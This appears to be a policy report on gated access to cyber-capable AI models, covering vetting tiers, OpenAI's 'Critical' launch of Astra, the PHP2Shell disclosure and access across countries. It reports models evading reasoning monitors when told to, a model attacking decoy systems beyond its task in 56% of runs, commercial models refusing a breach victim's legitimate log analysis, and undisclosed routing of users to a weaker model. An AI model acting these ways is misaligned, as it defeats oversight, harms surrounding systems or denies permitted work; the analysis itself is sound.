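An individual has to show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team Access also has to show evidence that it does such work, such as recognised testing credentials or a redacted report from a past job. The US government takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access. Glasswing members move into that tier without a new review for current models. Anthropic still prohibits some uses in that tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

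These schemes give developers a new kind of influence. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools, and access to models has become a competitive advantage for security firms.

Anthropic also serves defenders outside the scheme. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't send the model their own instructions, so they can't ask it for an exploit. A person must approve each patch.

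Security firms can apply to serve their own customers in a similar way, but Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. Serving customers through these firms seems the most promising way to reach small organisations, because it depends more on trusting the product's design than on trusting each user. The list of flaws a product finds is still sensitive, because someone who scans a copy of a widely used open-source program might learn of weaknesses in everyone else's copy.

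Google both uses and distributes Anthropic's models. It was a Glasswing launch partner and is helping Anthropic draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Customers who want verified access through Google Cloud's Agent Platform must link their project to Anthropic's verification system and turn on data sharing, so Anthropic can still monitor what they do.

The June split between a general and a restricted version has continued through two further generations of the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model available to all paying subscribers and through the large clouds, with flagged security questions still sent to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same underlying model, available only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. Both start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so approved users pay nothing extra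 to use the model without those safeguards.

### Launching a model rated "Critical"

OpenAI's written rule for such launches is its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find zero-days in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached this level, the first of its models to do so. It launched the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

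The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it assembled 20 newer ones from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. While working on them, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as a hardened browser opened a single file.

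OpenAI bases the rating on what the model can do with the right tools and access, but bases the decision to launch it publicly on what users can do with it once the safeguards are on. Under the framework, a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before launch, but does not forbid the launch. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to launch it.

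One of those safeguards is the model's training. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and later monitoring have to catch the rest, about one attempt in twelve. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

OpenAI also runs monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop the model if it seems to be doing something unauthorised. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules in ordinary tests, but evasion still matters because the monitors are meant to catch the cases where the model does break them.

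The reasoning behind the launch is coherent, but OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, rated the model and decided that the safeguards were good enough. The UK institute's later results on the Zero Energy network support the Critical rating. They are not evidence of whether the safeguards work, because the testers had switched them off.

For most users, GPT-6 Astra resembles Fable. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public model would review code for security but would not create exploits. OpenAI planned to open advanced security work to Daybreak Blue users after the first group of testers.

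OpenAI expected its checks to raise some false alarms. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the checks could interrupt long tasks that had nothing to do with security. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but for customers who call the model from their own software, the task stops.

OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. It also has cyber safeguards, which had to be turned off for the UK institute's tests. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 compares it with a model called GPT-6 Cyber, so OpenAI seems to have kept making separate versions for security work.

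### Stolen accounts, leaks and stolen weights

Vetted accounts have fewer blocks, which makes them more valuable to thieves. Software often logs in to a model with an API key, a kind of long password, and anyone who copies the key can use the account. Anthropic requires customers in its Defense Access tier to replace their keys at least every seven days, but a thief could still use a stolen key for several days. From 15 December it will stop accepting these long-lived keys in that tier, as it already has in the higher tiers. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key since 1 September.

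These controls don't stop an approved user from selling access. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported illegal resale of access to closed models in general. It was not describing the vetted tiers, but a reseller could charge more for a vetted account.

A partner can also leak without losing control of its account. Anthropic vets the organisation, but any member of its staff may be using the model. On Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user automatically. The caps of 75 and 25 users limit this risk in the higher tiers, where applicants must also run background checks. However, Anthropic relies on the organisation's own declaration that many of these controls are in place. If an employee copies an exploit out of the system, the stored records may show who obtained it, which helps deter people who expect to be caught.

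An earlier version of the programme's rules shows that Anthropic worries about this kind of leak. Its possible grounds for refusal included the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or force an organisation to hand over its access.

Lists of approved users and classifiers offer no protection if someone steals the weights. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, so losing the weights behind the public product would be as dangerous as losing those behind the restricted one. OpenAI says it now encrypts saved copies of Astra and isolates its development systems more strictly. Anthropic has to rely partly on others to protect the weights, since Google manages one of the cloud versions of Fable 5.2.

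Distillation copies a model by training another model on its answers. It is slower than stealing the model but requires no break-in. When Fable's classifiers flag a possible attempt, they route the questions to Opus 4.8, so the copier gets a weaker model's answers. This works only if the classifiers detect the attempt, which is harder when the copier spreads the questions over many accounts.

Access rules also can't prevent harm when the developer is running the model, as happened in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI afterwards built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems when its assigned task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This result shows a clear improvement on the failure OpenAI had just seen, but it is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has yet thought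 to test for.

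## Does holding a model back give defenders useful time?

Anthropic started Project Glasswing so that defenders could use a powerful model before attackers had one as capable. This head start is worth having only if the defenders with early access find the flaws that attackers would have found, and if software makers write fixes and owners install them before attackers catch up. The benefit of preventing those attacks must also outweigh the harm of keeping the model from everyone else, including most defenders.

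Early users find many flaws. There is much weaker evidence that fixes reach people's machines in time, and estimates of what is lost by delaying wider release are mostly guesswork.

### What a lead could buy

A longer lead lets defenders fix more flaws before attackers get the model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a new model would reveal the same flaws to both sides, but defenders get it first and fix half of the remaining flaws every 60 days. A flaw counts as fixed only once owners have installed the patch. The share fixed after *t* days is 1 − 2^(−*t*/60), so defenders fix about 65% of the flaws with a 90-day lead and about 29% with a 30-day lead. If the programme reaches only half of the affected software, both figures halve.

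| Lead | Programme reaches all affected software | Programme reaches half of it | Reaches all, but patches take 30 days to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 days | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| 30 days | 29% | 15% | 0% |
| 90 days | 65% | 32% | 50% |
| 107 days | 71% | 35% | 59% |

The two leads come from the British tests of Mythos Preview. It was 23 days before another company's model was reported to have finished the same simulated network, and 107 days before an open-weight model was. The 60-day pace is an assumption that makes the arithmetic easy.

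Defenders fix fewer flaws in each extra month of lead than in the month before, because fewer are left. This favours a short lead, but it must last longer than makers take to write the patches. If they need 30 days, a 30-day lead leaves defenders no time to install them.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

In June OpenAI started Patch the Planet, a programme that helps open-source projects find and repair flaws. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said at the time that its models were finding flaws faster than defenders could fix them. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits worked full-time on 19 projects with GPT-5.5-Cyber. In its early notes, OpenAI counted hundreds of security issues and dozens of merged patches. Many of the other issues were still going through private disclosure, so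 the gap between issues found and patches merged should have narrowed since.

OpenAI sells tools for this work, but the people who receive the reports describe the same problem. A small group of volunteers and paid contractors handles security for PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. One of them describes the workload in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities. It also closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, about seven for every vulnerability published, and still had a backlog.

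AI has made bug reports much easier to write, but people still have to spend time checking them. Daubois says that ruling out a crash report that can't be reproduced takes as long as confirming a real bug. Projects that rely on GitHub, the code-hosting site, to issue official vulnerability numbers can wait weeks for a review.

Restricted models can also speed up some of this work. The PHP team uses Daybreak Red, OpenAI's most restricted tier, to test whether a claimed attack works and to group reports that share a cause. A count of discovered flaws doesn't include this benefit of early access. But a person still decides every case and writes or reviews every patch.

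Once a patch exists, owners still have to install it. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP in October (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). At least 758,000 of them, about 15%, disclosed a version so old that PHP's makers no longer repair it. Only 85,000 were running the latest versions available before that month's emergency patches. These are rough indicators, because many servers don't disclose their version and a server that runs PHP isn't necessarily open to attack. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never get the patch.

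If Talos is right, PHP's situation is closer to the table's half-reach column than to its full-reach column, even with every PHP maintainer in the programme. Software that updates itself, as many WordPress sites did in July, does better.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The emergency patches fixed two flaws that researchers call PHP2Shell. In the first, when a request ran out of memory at the wrong moment, PHP could keep half-built internal data and later use it as if it were complete. On one common type of server, an outsider could exploit this before any of the website's own code ran. The second flaw could leave PHP pointing to memory that belonged to an earlier request, and a later request might then use that memory.

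PHP's developers had known about the memory problem for two years. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer saw the first signs in 2024 while fixing a different problem from an outside audit. The security team drafted several repairs, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree. Nobody knew of a working attack, so the repair stalled for months. The Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

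PHP then got the kind of head start that Anthropic had in mind, when the Foundation and a partner organisation scanned it with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026. The scan did not lead to a fix for the memory problem. The repair became the top priority only on 11 August, when a researcher at the security firm Calif reported an attack that worked without special conditions. Calif had begun its audit 12 days earlier as part of Patch the Planet. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause, also on 11 August, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August.

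This is evidence of rediscovery, where separate people find the same flaw. If defenders rediscover a flaw within two weeks, attackers with similar tools might too, and then keeping it secret wouldn't protect anyone for long. But one case can't show how common this is. Calif and OpenAI were also working in the same programme, perhaps with similar methods, so their finds are less independent than they look. The researchers had also set out to audit PHP, whereas an attacker would first have to choose it as a target.

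The discovery of the PHP flaws was only partly a success for public models, though people often describe it as one. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model. But Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports that the programme gave open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted cyber models. Calif may therefore have met fewer blocks than an ordinary customer would.

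The patch came out on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. The Foundation says that several people worked on it full-time, eventually through weekends, and that this would have been impossible without its funding. In the illustration, if patches take 71 days to write, only about 20% of flaws are fixed by the end of a 90-day lead. PHP was probably a slow case because the flaws were in parts of the language that almost every request uses, but such flaws are the ones defenders most need to fix during a head start.

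The people involved kept the secret for about ten weeks, but details leaked in the last two days. On 20 October the flaws' official numbers began to circulate online. Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working, and copies spread after it deleted the original. Early on 21 October the software distributor Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance, shipped it before the agreed time, so attackers could study it while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified the early release. The developer Eric Barnes disputed those reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). The Foundation brought publication forward by a day, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

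Attackers may have started even earlier. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) includes a statement in which Amazon says it recorded an attempt on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, three days before the numbers circulated. If Amazon identified the attempt correctly, someone outside the group had either heard about the flaw or found it independently.

The early attacks were small, as far as anyone could see. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that a fleet of decoys received its first suspicious request about 16 hours before the patch, and requests from nine addresses over 48 hours. The decoys could record attempts but not be broken into.

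Reports of what came next seem to conflict. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, describes "mass activity" soon after the patches came out. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports successful attacks but no mass exploitation by late October. Both accounts can be true if most of the activity was scanning and failed attempts.

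Supporters of wide distribution can point out that GPT-5.6 had been publicly available for months without the feared wave of attacks. This is some evidence for their view, but many sites had shut down or patched in a hurry, Cloudflare and others had prepared protections in advance, and quiet break-ins may take months to be discovered. Supporters of restriction can point out that Calif needed 12 days to produce a working attack, while the maintainers needed 71 to repair the flaw. An attacker who started with the same model on the same day would have had about two months to use the attack before the repair.

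The October patch was also incomplete, so a head start that ended on the day of its release would have ended too early. Someone made a related flaw public two days later, and on 19 November *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) still described the repair as forthcoming. Later that day PHP fixed seven critical flaws, including one that the October repair had left partly open (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same route. All this attention is probably making PHP safer.

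### Who is delayed more, attackers or defenders?

Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that restricting a model delays only those who can't get something comparable elsewhere. A state agency might steal the model's weights, train a copy on its answers, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model. A small hospital usually can't, so a restriction meant to delay the agency may mainly delay the hospital.

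Commey turns this into a mathematical model of whether a developer should publish an AI model's weights. Users fall into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries will work to get a substitute if the developer withholds the AI model. Opportunistic attackers will misuse an AI model that is easy to get but won't go to much trouble for it. Defenders are many separate organisations and software maintainers. The developer can keep control of access, admit selected defenders first and publish later, publish at once with safeguards, or publish at once with almost none.

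Commey assumes that under restriction, each group gets an adequate substitute at a random time. The rate is constant, so a group without a substitute has the same chance of getting one in the next week however long it has already waited. With a rate of *r* per year, the chance of having one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*). Commey starts with rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

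After a year of withholding, sophisticated adversaries would have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders a 50% chance. Publishing the weights raises both to 100%, which adds 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. In general, withholding causes a longer delay for whichever group finds substitutes more slowly. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, so publishing raises the adversaries' probability of having the capability by 3.7 times as much as the defenders'.

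This comparison assumes that both groups can get equal use from the model. If adversaries can do five times as much with it, publishing may help them more even if they would soon have had a substitute anyway. The comparison also leaves out opportunistic attackers, who have almost no substitutes and so would gain nearly the full benefit of the model from its publication. In this analysis, they are the main reason to restrict it.

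Commey also calculates how likely a head start is to work. A selected defender has to put protection in place before adversaries get a substitute and before the developer publishes. If defenders deploy at rate *m*, adversaries find substitutes at rate *s* and the head start lasts *w* years, the probability is

*m* / (*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*w*)).

The first part is the chance that the defender beats the adversary in a race with no deadline. The second is the chance that the race ends before the head start does.

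The formula removes an optimistic assumption from the earlier illustration, that attackers get nothing until day 90. Fixing half of the flaws every 60 days is a rate of about 4.2 a year. If adversaries can succeed at any time, at Commey's rate of 0.95 a year, the share of flaws fixed ahead of them by day 90 is about 59% rather than 65%. If they need only three months on average, the share is about 45%.

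Slow defenders are unlikely to succeed however long their head start. With *m* at 0.5 and *s* at 4, they have an 11% chance with a one-year head start and hardly more with an unlimited one.

Commey ranks the four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time and subtracting a one-time penalty for whatever the developer can't undo. With the starting values, the best policy is to admit selected defenders for 1.72 years and then publish with safeguards. Publishing immediately with safeguards is a close second, and permanent control is a distant third. Commey warns against taking the 1.72 years as advice, since the calculation capped that period at two years.

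Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Immediate publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted publication in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the values Commey chose to try and don't measure how likely each policy is to be right. When Commey widened the ranges, permanent control came out best in 32.3% of combinations, almost level with safeguarded publication. Permanent control did best where opportunistic misuse was severe, coming out ahead in 38.2% of cases in the highest quarter of the misuse range and 2.5% in the lowest.

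The ranking is therefore little help in deciding what a developer should do. The model is more useful as a list of things to measure. Nobody knows the two substitution rates, and Commey concedes that the lag between open and closed models doesn't reveal them. An open-weight model is released to everyone on the same day, but the developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it, which a government can afford but a small charity can't. The constant rates also rule out shared events such as a rival's launch, through which many attackers and defenders would get a substitute.

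### Applying the model to remote access

Commey's model concerns open weights, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI offer their cyber-capable models by remote access. The comparison of substitution rates and the formula for a head start still apply, because neither depends on how users access an AI model.

The ranking of policies does not carry over so easily to remote access. In Commey's model, much of the downside of publishing weights is that nobody can recall them, and Commey assumes that skilled attackers will remove an open model's safeguards. Neither applies to remote access, so a wide remote launch is less risky than publication.

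Commey's model also has no separate policy for a general launch with strict classifiers, like that of Fable 5. Commey groups all hosted and gated access together and assumes it brings in only 18% as much defensive participation as open weights. That figure might be reasonable for Glasswing, but the right one for Fable depends on how much useful defensive work the classifiers let through.

Vetting can also change the result. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its basic defensive tier within two days. A defender approved that quickly loses almost no time, while an attacker still has to steal an account, find a jailbreak or wait for a rival model. By Commey's reasoning, restriction then delays mainly attackers. This no longer holds if small defenders don't know they can apply or can't pass the checks.

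### More defenders, or fewer attackers?

The case for wide distribution is that nobody can predict who will find the next important flaw. Searchlight Cyber found the WordPress flaws by adapting a prompt that OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem. According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, Searchlight told GPT-5.6 Sol to look for a complete route into WordPress without a password, using up to four agents and at least six hours. Techzine adds that GPT-5.6 Sol allows a fairly broad range of security work, unlike Fable 5. Fable 5 might well have refused the same search under its stricter rules.

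Refusals can also hurt defenders responding to an attack. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Commey recounts that the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to do this, which most victims would lack. Hugging Face still recommended that providers keep their safeguards and that defenders prepare a fallback.

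More defenders don't automatically mean faster fixes, however. The extra reports go to the same few maintainers, and many of the reports are duplicates or mistakes. The PHP case was a partial exception, because reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz showed how serious the problem was and ended a two-year stalemate. But the repair still took 71 days. Funding for maintainers might have shortened that time more than another team looking for flaws.

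The usual argument against wide distribution is that an attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders have to fix them all, and many systems never get patched. A published fix can make those systems less safe, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch. If attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway, the owners of unpatched systems lose little, and everyone who installs the fix gains. But those owners would have been safer if no one had looked for a flaw that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for ten years.

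But the reply is a weak argument for a temporary head start, because an owner who never installs patches is no safer after 90 days than after 30. Only a permanent restriction would protect that owner, and a developer can't provide one once rivals or open-weight models catch up. The delay helps where makers can fix flaws quickly and updates install automatically, as with a web browser or a phone. Old PHP servers that nobody maintains need someone to replace the software, put a protective filter in front of it or take it offline.

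Commey suggests tying a head start to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a number of months. This makes sense, because the number of months elapsed doesn't show whether anyone has used the time. Milestones would also require developers to publish how many of the flaws their partners found are now fixed on users' machines, a figure that Anthropic's June update on Glasswing did not include.

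## Which defenders and which countries should get access?

Early access to a restricted model protects only the defenders who receive it and the people who use the software they fix. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly chosen those defenders themselves, though the US government has become increasingly involved. Every criterion they could use would exclude some defenders who have a good case for access.

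### Five ways to choose

| Criterion | Reason for it | Who tends to miss out |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Attacks on power or hospitals endanger lives | Small software makers that infrastructure depends on |
| Widely used software | One patch can protect millions of people | Makers of specialised products, volunteers whose code sits unnoticed inside other programs |
| Security record | Careful users are less likely to leak | Independent researchers, organisations with little money |
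| Nationality | It keeps the model from foreign rivals | Foreign banks, foreign staff of domestic firms |
| Alliance | Allies share networks and intelligence | Neutral countries and many poorer ones |

A hospital counts as critical infrastructure, but it rarely writes the software it runs. If a model finds a flaw in the patient records system, the hospital has to report the flaw and wait for the supplier to fix it, so the hospital would usually gain more if the supplier had the model. A model can directly help a hospital check its network settings or investigate a break-in, but those jobs seldom require a model that builds exploits.

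Giving access to the makers of widely used software favours large suppliers, but volunteers maintain much important code. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an estimate that 98% of codebases contain open-source components. It proposes a voluntary scheme in which governments, companies and infrastructure operators sponsor open-source projects and lend their maintainers skilled people or AI tools. The maintainers might then not need to qualify for access themselves, but projects without a sponsor would still get no help from the scheme.

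A good security record makes a leak less likely, but organisations without one often need the most help. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old systems on small budgets. AI makes them cheaper to attack, and they can't adopt AI defences. A login to Mythos would do little for them, and a security firm that runs the model on their behalf would probably help more. Independent researchers may have the skill to use the model but no institution to vouch for them.

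Nationality is poor evidence of intent. A rule based on it would bar a foreign engineer at an American bank while admitting an American criminal. Nationality is also hard to check. Woodward and Rogoyski, for example, describe a 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used ordinary commercial accounts to run Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the attacks succeeded.

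When access depends on alliances, governments bargain over it. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reported in May that three Japanese banks had apparently received Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. No one has shown that the meeting led to the banks' access, but a bank in a country without such meetings might reasonably wonder whether it did.

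Selective access can also be unfair to competitors. A bank that gets access early can find its own flaws sooner and have safer systems than its rivals, simply because it was chosen. JPMorganChase was among Glasswing's first partners, and other American banks followed while European ones waited. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, objected that all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026).

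### Power in a few hands

Some critics object to gated access as a lasting policy, and better criteria would not satisfy them. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, published in late June 2026 by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that gating concentrates power in a few companies and US agencies. It also argues that trying to keep attackers from getting access takes money and attention from patching and other basic defences.

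At launch, Anthropic told users when Fable 5 switched a question about hacking to a weaker model, but not when it switched because of suspected distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. AI researchers found out and protested, and within two days, on 11 June, Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too. The episode shows that a company that controls access can quietly decide how good an answer each person gets, at least until people find out.

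The power of government agencies may be harder to correct. The June order followed a public clash between Anthropic and the administration over military uses of its models. The Stimson Center argues that officials can use export controls and model reviews to discipline a company as well as to reduce risk, so outsiders should scrutinise these measures on both grounds. It doesn't claim to know that the order was a punishment.

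Its claim about money is weaker. It notes that the administration, while tightening control over models, proposed cutting $700 million from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in 2027. The cut and the controls can both be mistakes without one having caused the other. Gating costs the government little, and Glasswing brought some money into open-source security. The claim about attention is more plausible, since senior officials spent much of June on one company's safeguards.

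The usual objection to wider access is that a leak becomes more likely as more organisations are included. If each of *n* organisations independently has a chance *p* of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an invented *p* of 0.1%, that is about 18% for 200 organisations and 86% for 2,000. Access can leak from a short list too. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos when only a few hundred organisations had it.

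Cancelling a stolen login doesn't recall an exploit that has already leaked, which supports giving a small group of defenders access to the most dangerous abilities and a much larger group access for ordinary defensive work. Both developers now use roughly this arrangement. It does little to reduce the concentration of control, because the same two companies, and increasingly one government, still decide who gets either kind of access. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind, but it objects to making the arrangement permanent.

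### What allies got, before and after June

ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* records that Glasswing's founding members were all American. Britain's AI Security Institute also got early access, testing Mythos Preview in April, and by the middle of that month Anthropic was planning to admit British banks. The Star's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) reported that banks elsewhere in Europe would follow once Anthropic had checked that it could extend access securely.

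EU institutions waited longer. In May Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the EU its newest model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a spokesman as saying that the Commission would obtain Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act began in August. Those powers let the Commission demand a model to evaluate its risks, but they don't entitle a hospital or a bank to use it.

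Around 1 June, Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Glasswing. Some press reports soon described the agency as having access, but the two sides were still negotiating terms. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, one issue was how far Anthropic could see into EU systems when European bodies used the model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that after the order of 12 June, the American firms Dragos and Cisco kept the older Mythos Preview while ENISA was cut off.

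ENISA's wait was only partly due to the order. Washington lifted it on 30 June, and a day later the Commission said the promised access had "not yet concretely materialized", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September and, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, did not get the newer version 5.1. By then OpenAI had given the agency GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). Having two suppliers helped ENISA when one was reluctant, but both are under US jurisdiction.

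Politicians abroad reacted strongly to the June shutdown. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model and British researchers had been studying it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight". Bracy reports both statements in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian teams lost access, sued the US government, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

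The most detailed official response was the European Commission's plan of 7 July. In it, the Commission accepts that safety may justify restricting access, but complains that developers often don't disclose how they choose who gets it. The Commission and ENISA are due to write a "Blueprint" by the end of 2026 that sets criteria for admitting public authorities, infrastructure operators, security firms and researchers. It will also set out what the EU would do if a developer or a foreign government withdrew a model. The Commission will also look into buying access jointly with member states.

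None of this requires a developer to give anyone access. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports that the plan has no legal force and that the EU's main bargaining strengths are its regulation and its market of about 450 million people. Common criteria could still help, since a developer could vet European applicants against one list instead of 27 national ones.

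### Depending on another country's models

Woodward and Rogoyski give the fullest account of this dependence. They argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, that another government can revoke that access, and that most countries can only partly replace those models with their own.

They support the first claim with cases in which AI helped defenders directly. In July 2025 an AI agent built by Google found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about it, and SQLite's makers patched it before anyone exploited it. A country whose defenders lack such tools while its enemies have them is in much the same position as a trailing-edge organisation. But the authors call the exposure "prospective rather than immediate", because most successful intrusions still rely on basic failings such as unpatched systems and default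 passwords. They also don't identify any attack that succeeded because defenders lost access to Fable or Mythos in June.

Their evidence that access can be revoked is stronger, because it was revoked. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the order bound Anthropic rather than the platforms. Buying the same model from two clouds would not have helped. Customers usually had no remedy under their contracts either.

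Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works, so the June intervention may not be a one-off, even though it lasted less than three weeks. Washington asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 later the same month, which supports their view. But two interventions in one month by one administration are weak evidence for a forecast.

The third claim is about cost. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend a run will cost over a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI processors costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, compared with about 5 megawatts for Isambard-AI, Britain's best public AI supercomputer. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the leading models.

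Woodward and Rogoyski report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a country with a tenth of a leading developer's computing power could match one of its models about 27 months later. Cheaper hardware would shorten the wait. But the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading models on hacking tasks, so a country that wants the most up-to-date model it can control would do better to download one than train one.

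The European Commission nevertheless wants Europe to build its own. It estimates that this would take hundreds of billions of euros, which public money could only partly cover, and argues that not building may cost even more. The Record compares the plan's pledges of €200 million and €100 million with the roughly $125 billion that Meta alone expects to spend on capital projects this year.

### What a dependent country can do

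Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining six measures. The first is for governments to negotiate for access as they do for energy supplies, asking for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy if access stops. Europe has leverage, such as the Dutch company ASML, which leads the world in the machines that print advanced chips. But a historical example they give suggests that such promises may be worth little. The United States once degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe built its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. A guarantee also requires concessions. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American technology.

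The second measure is to run models domestically. A government can put an open-weight or licensed model on computers it controls and use it for sensitive public services and infrastructure. The estimated cost is tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, which many countries that could never train a leading model can afford. Such a model can sort through security logs, review code and rank patches by urgency.

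The third is open-weight models, kept as insurance. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. In practice the producing countries are the United States and China, so a British power company using a supplier from each would depend partly on a service run from China, which its regulator would probably refuse. Paying for an American service and keeping a Chinese model on domestic machines is more realistic. Woodward and Rogoyski also advise storing the weights locally, because a government can close a download site too, and regularly practising the switch to the reserve model.

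Open-weight models are only a partial backup for American ones. Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model in their account, still trails the best American models at building exploits and is too expensive for many small organisations to run themselves. In July, reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models drew protests from startups and from companies including Microsoft and Nvidia. If the United States controlled its allies' access to both American models and Chinese open-weight ones, the backup would depend on the same government as the service it was meant to replace. China could also stop publishing its best models.

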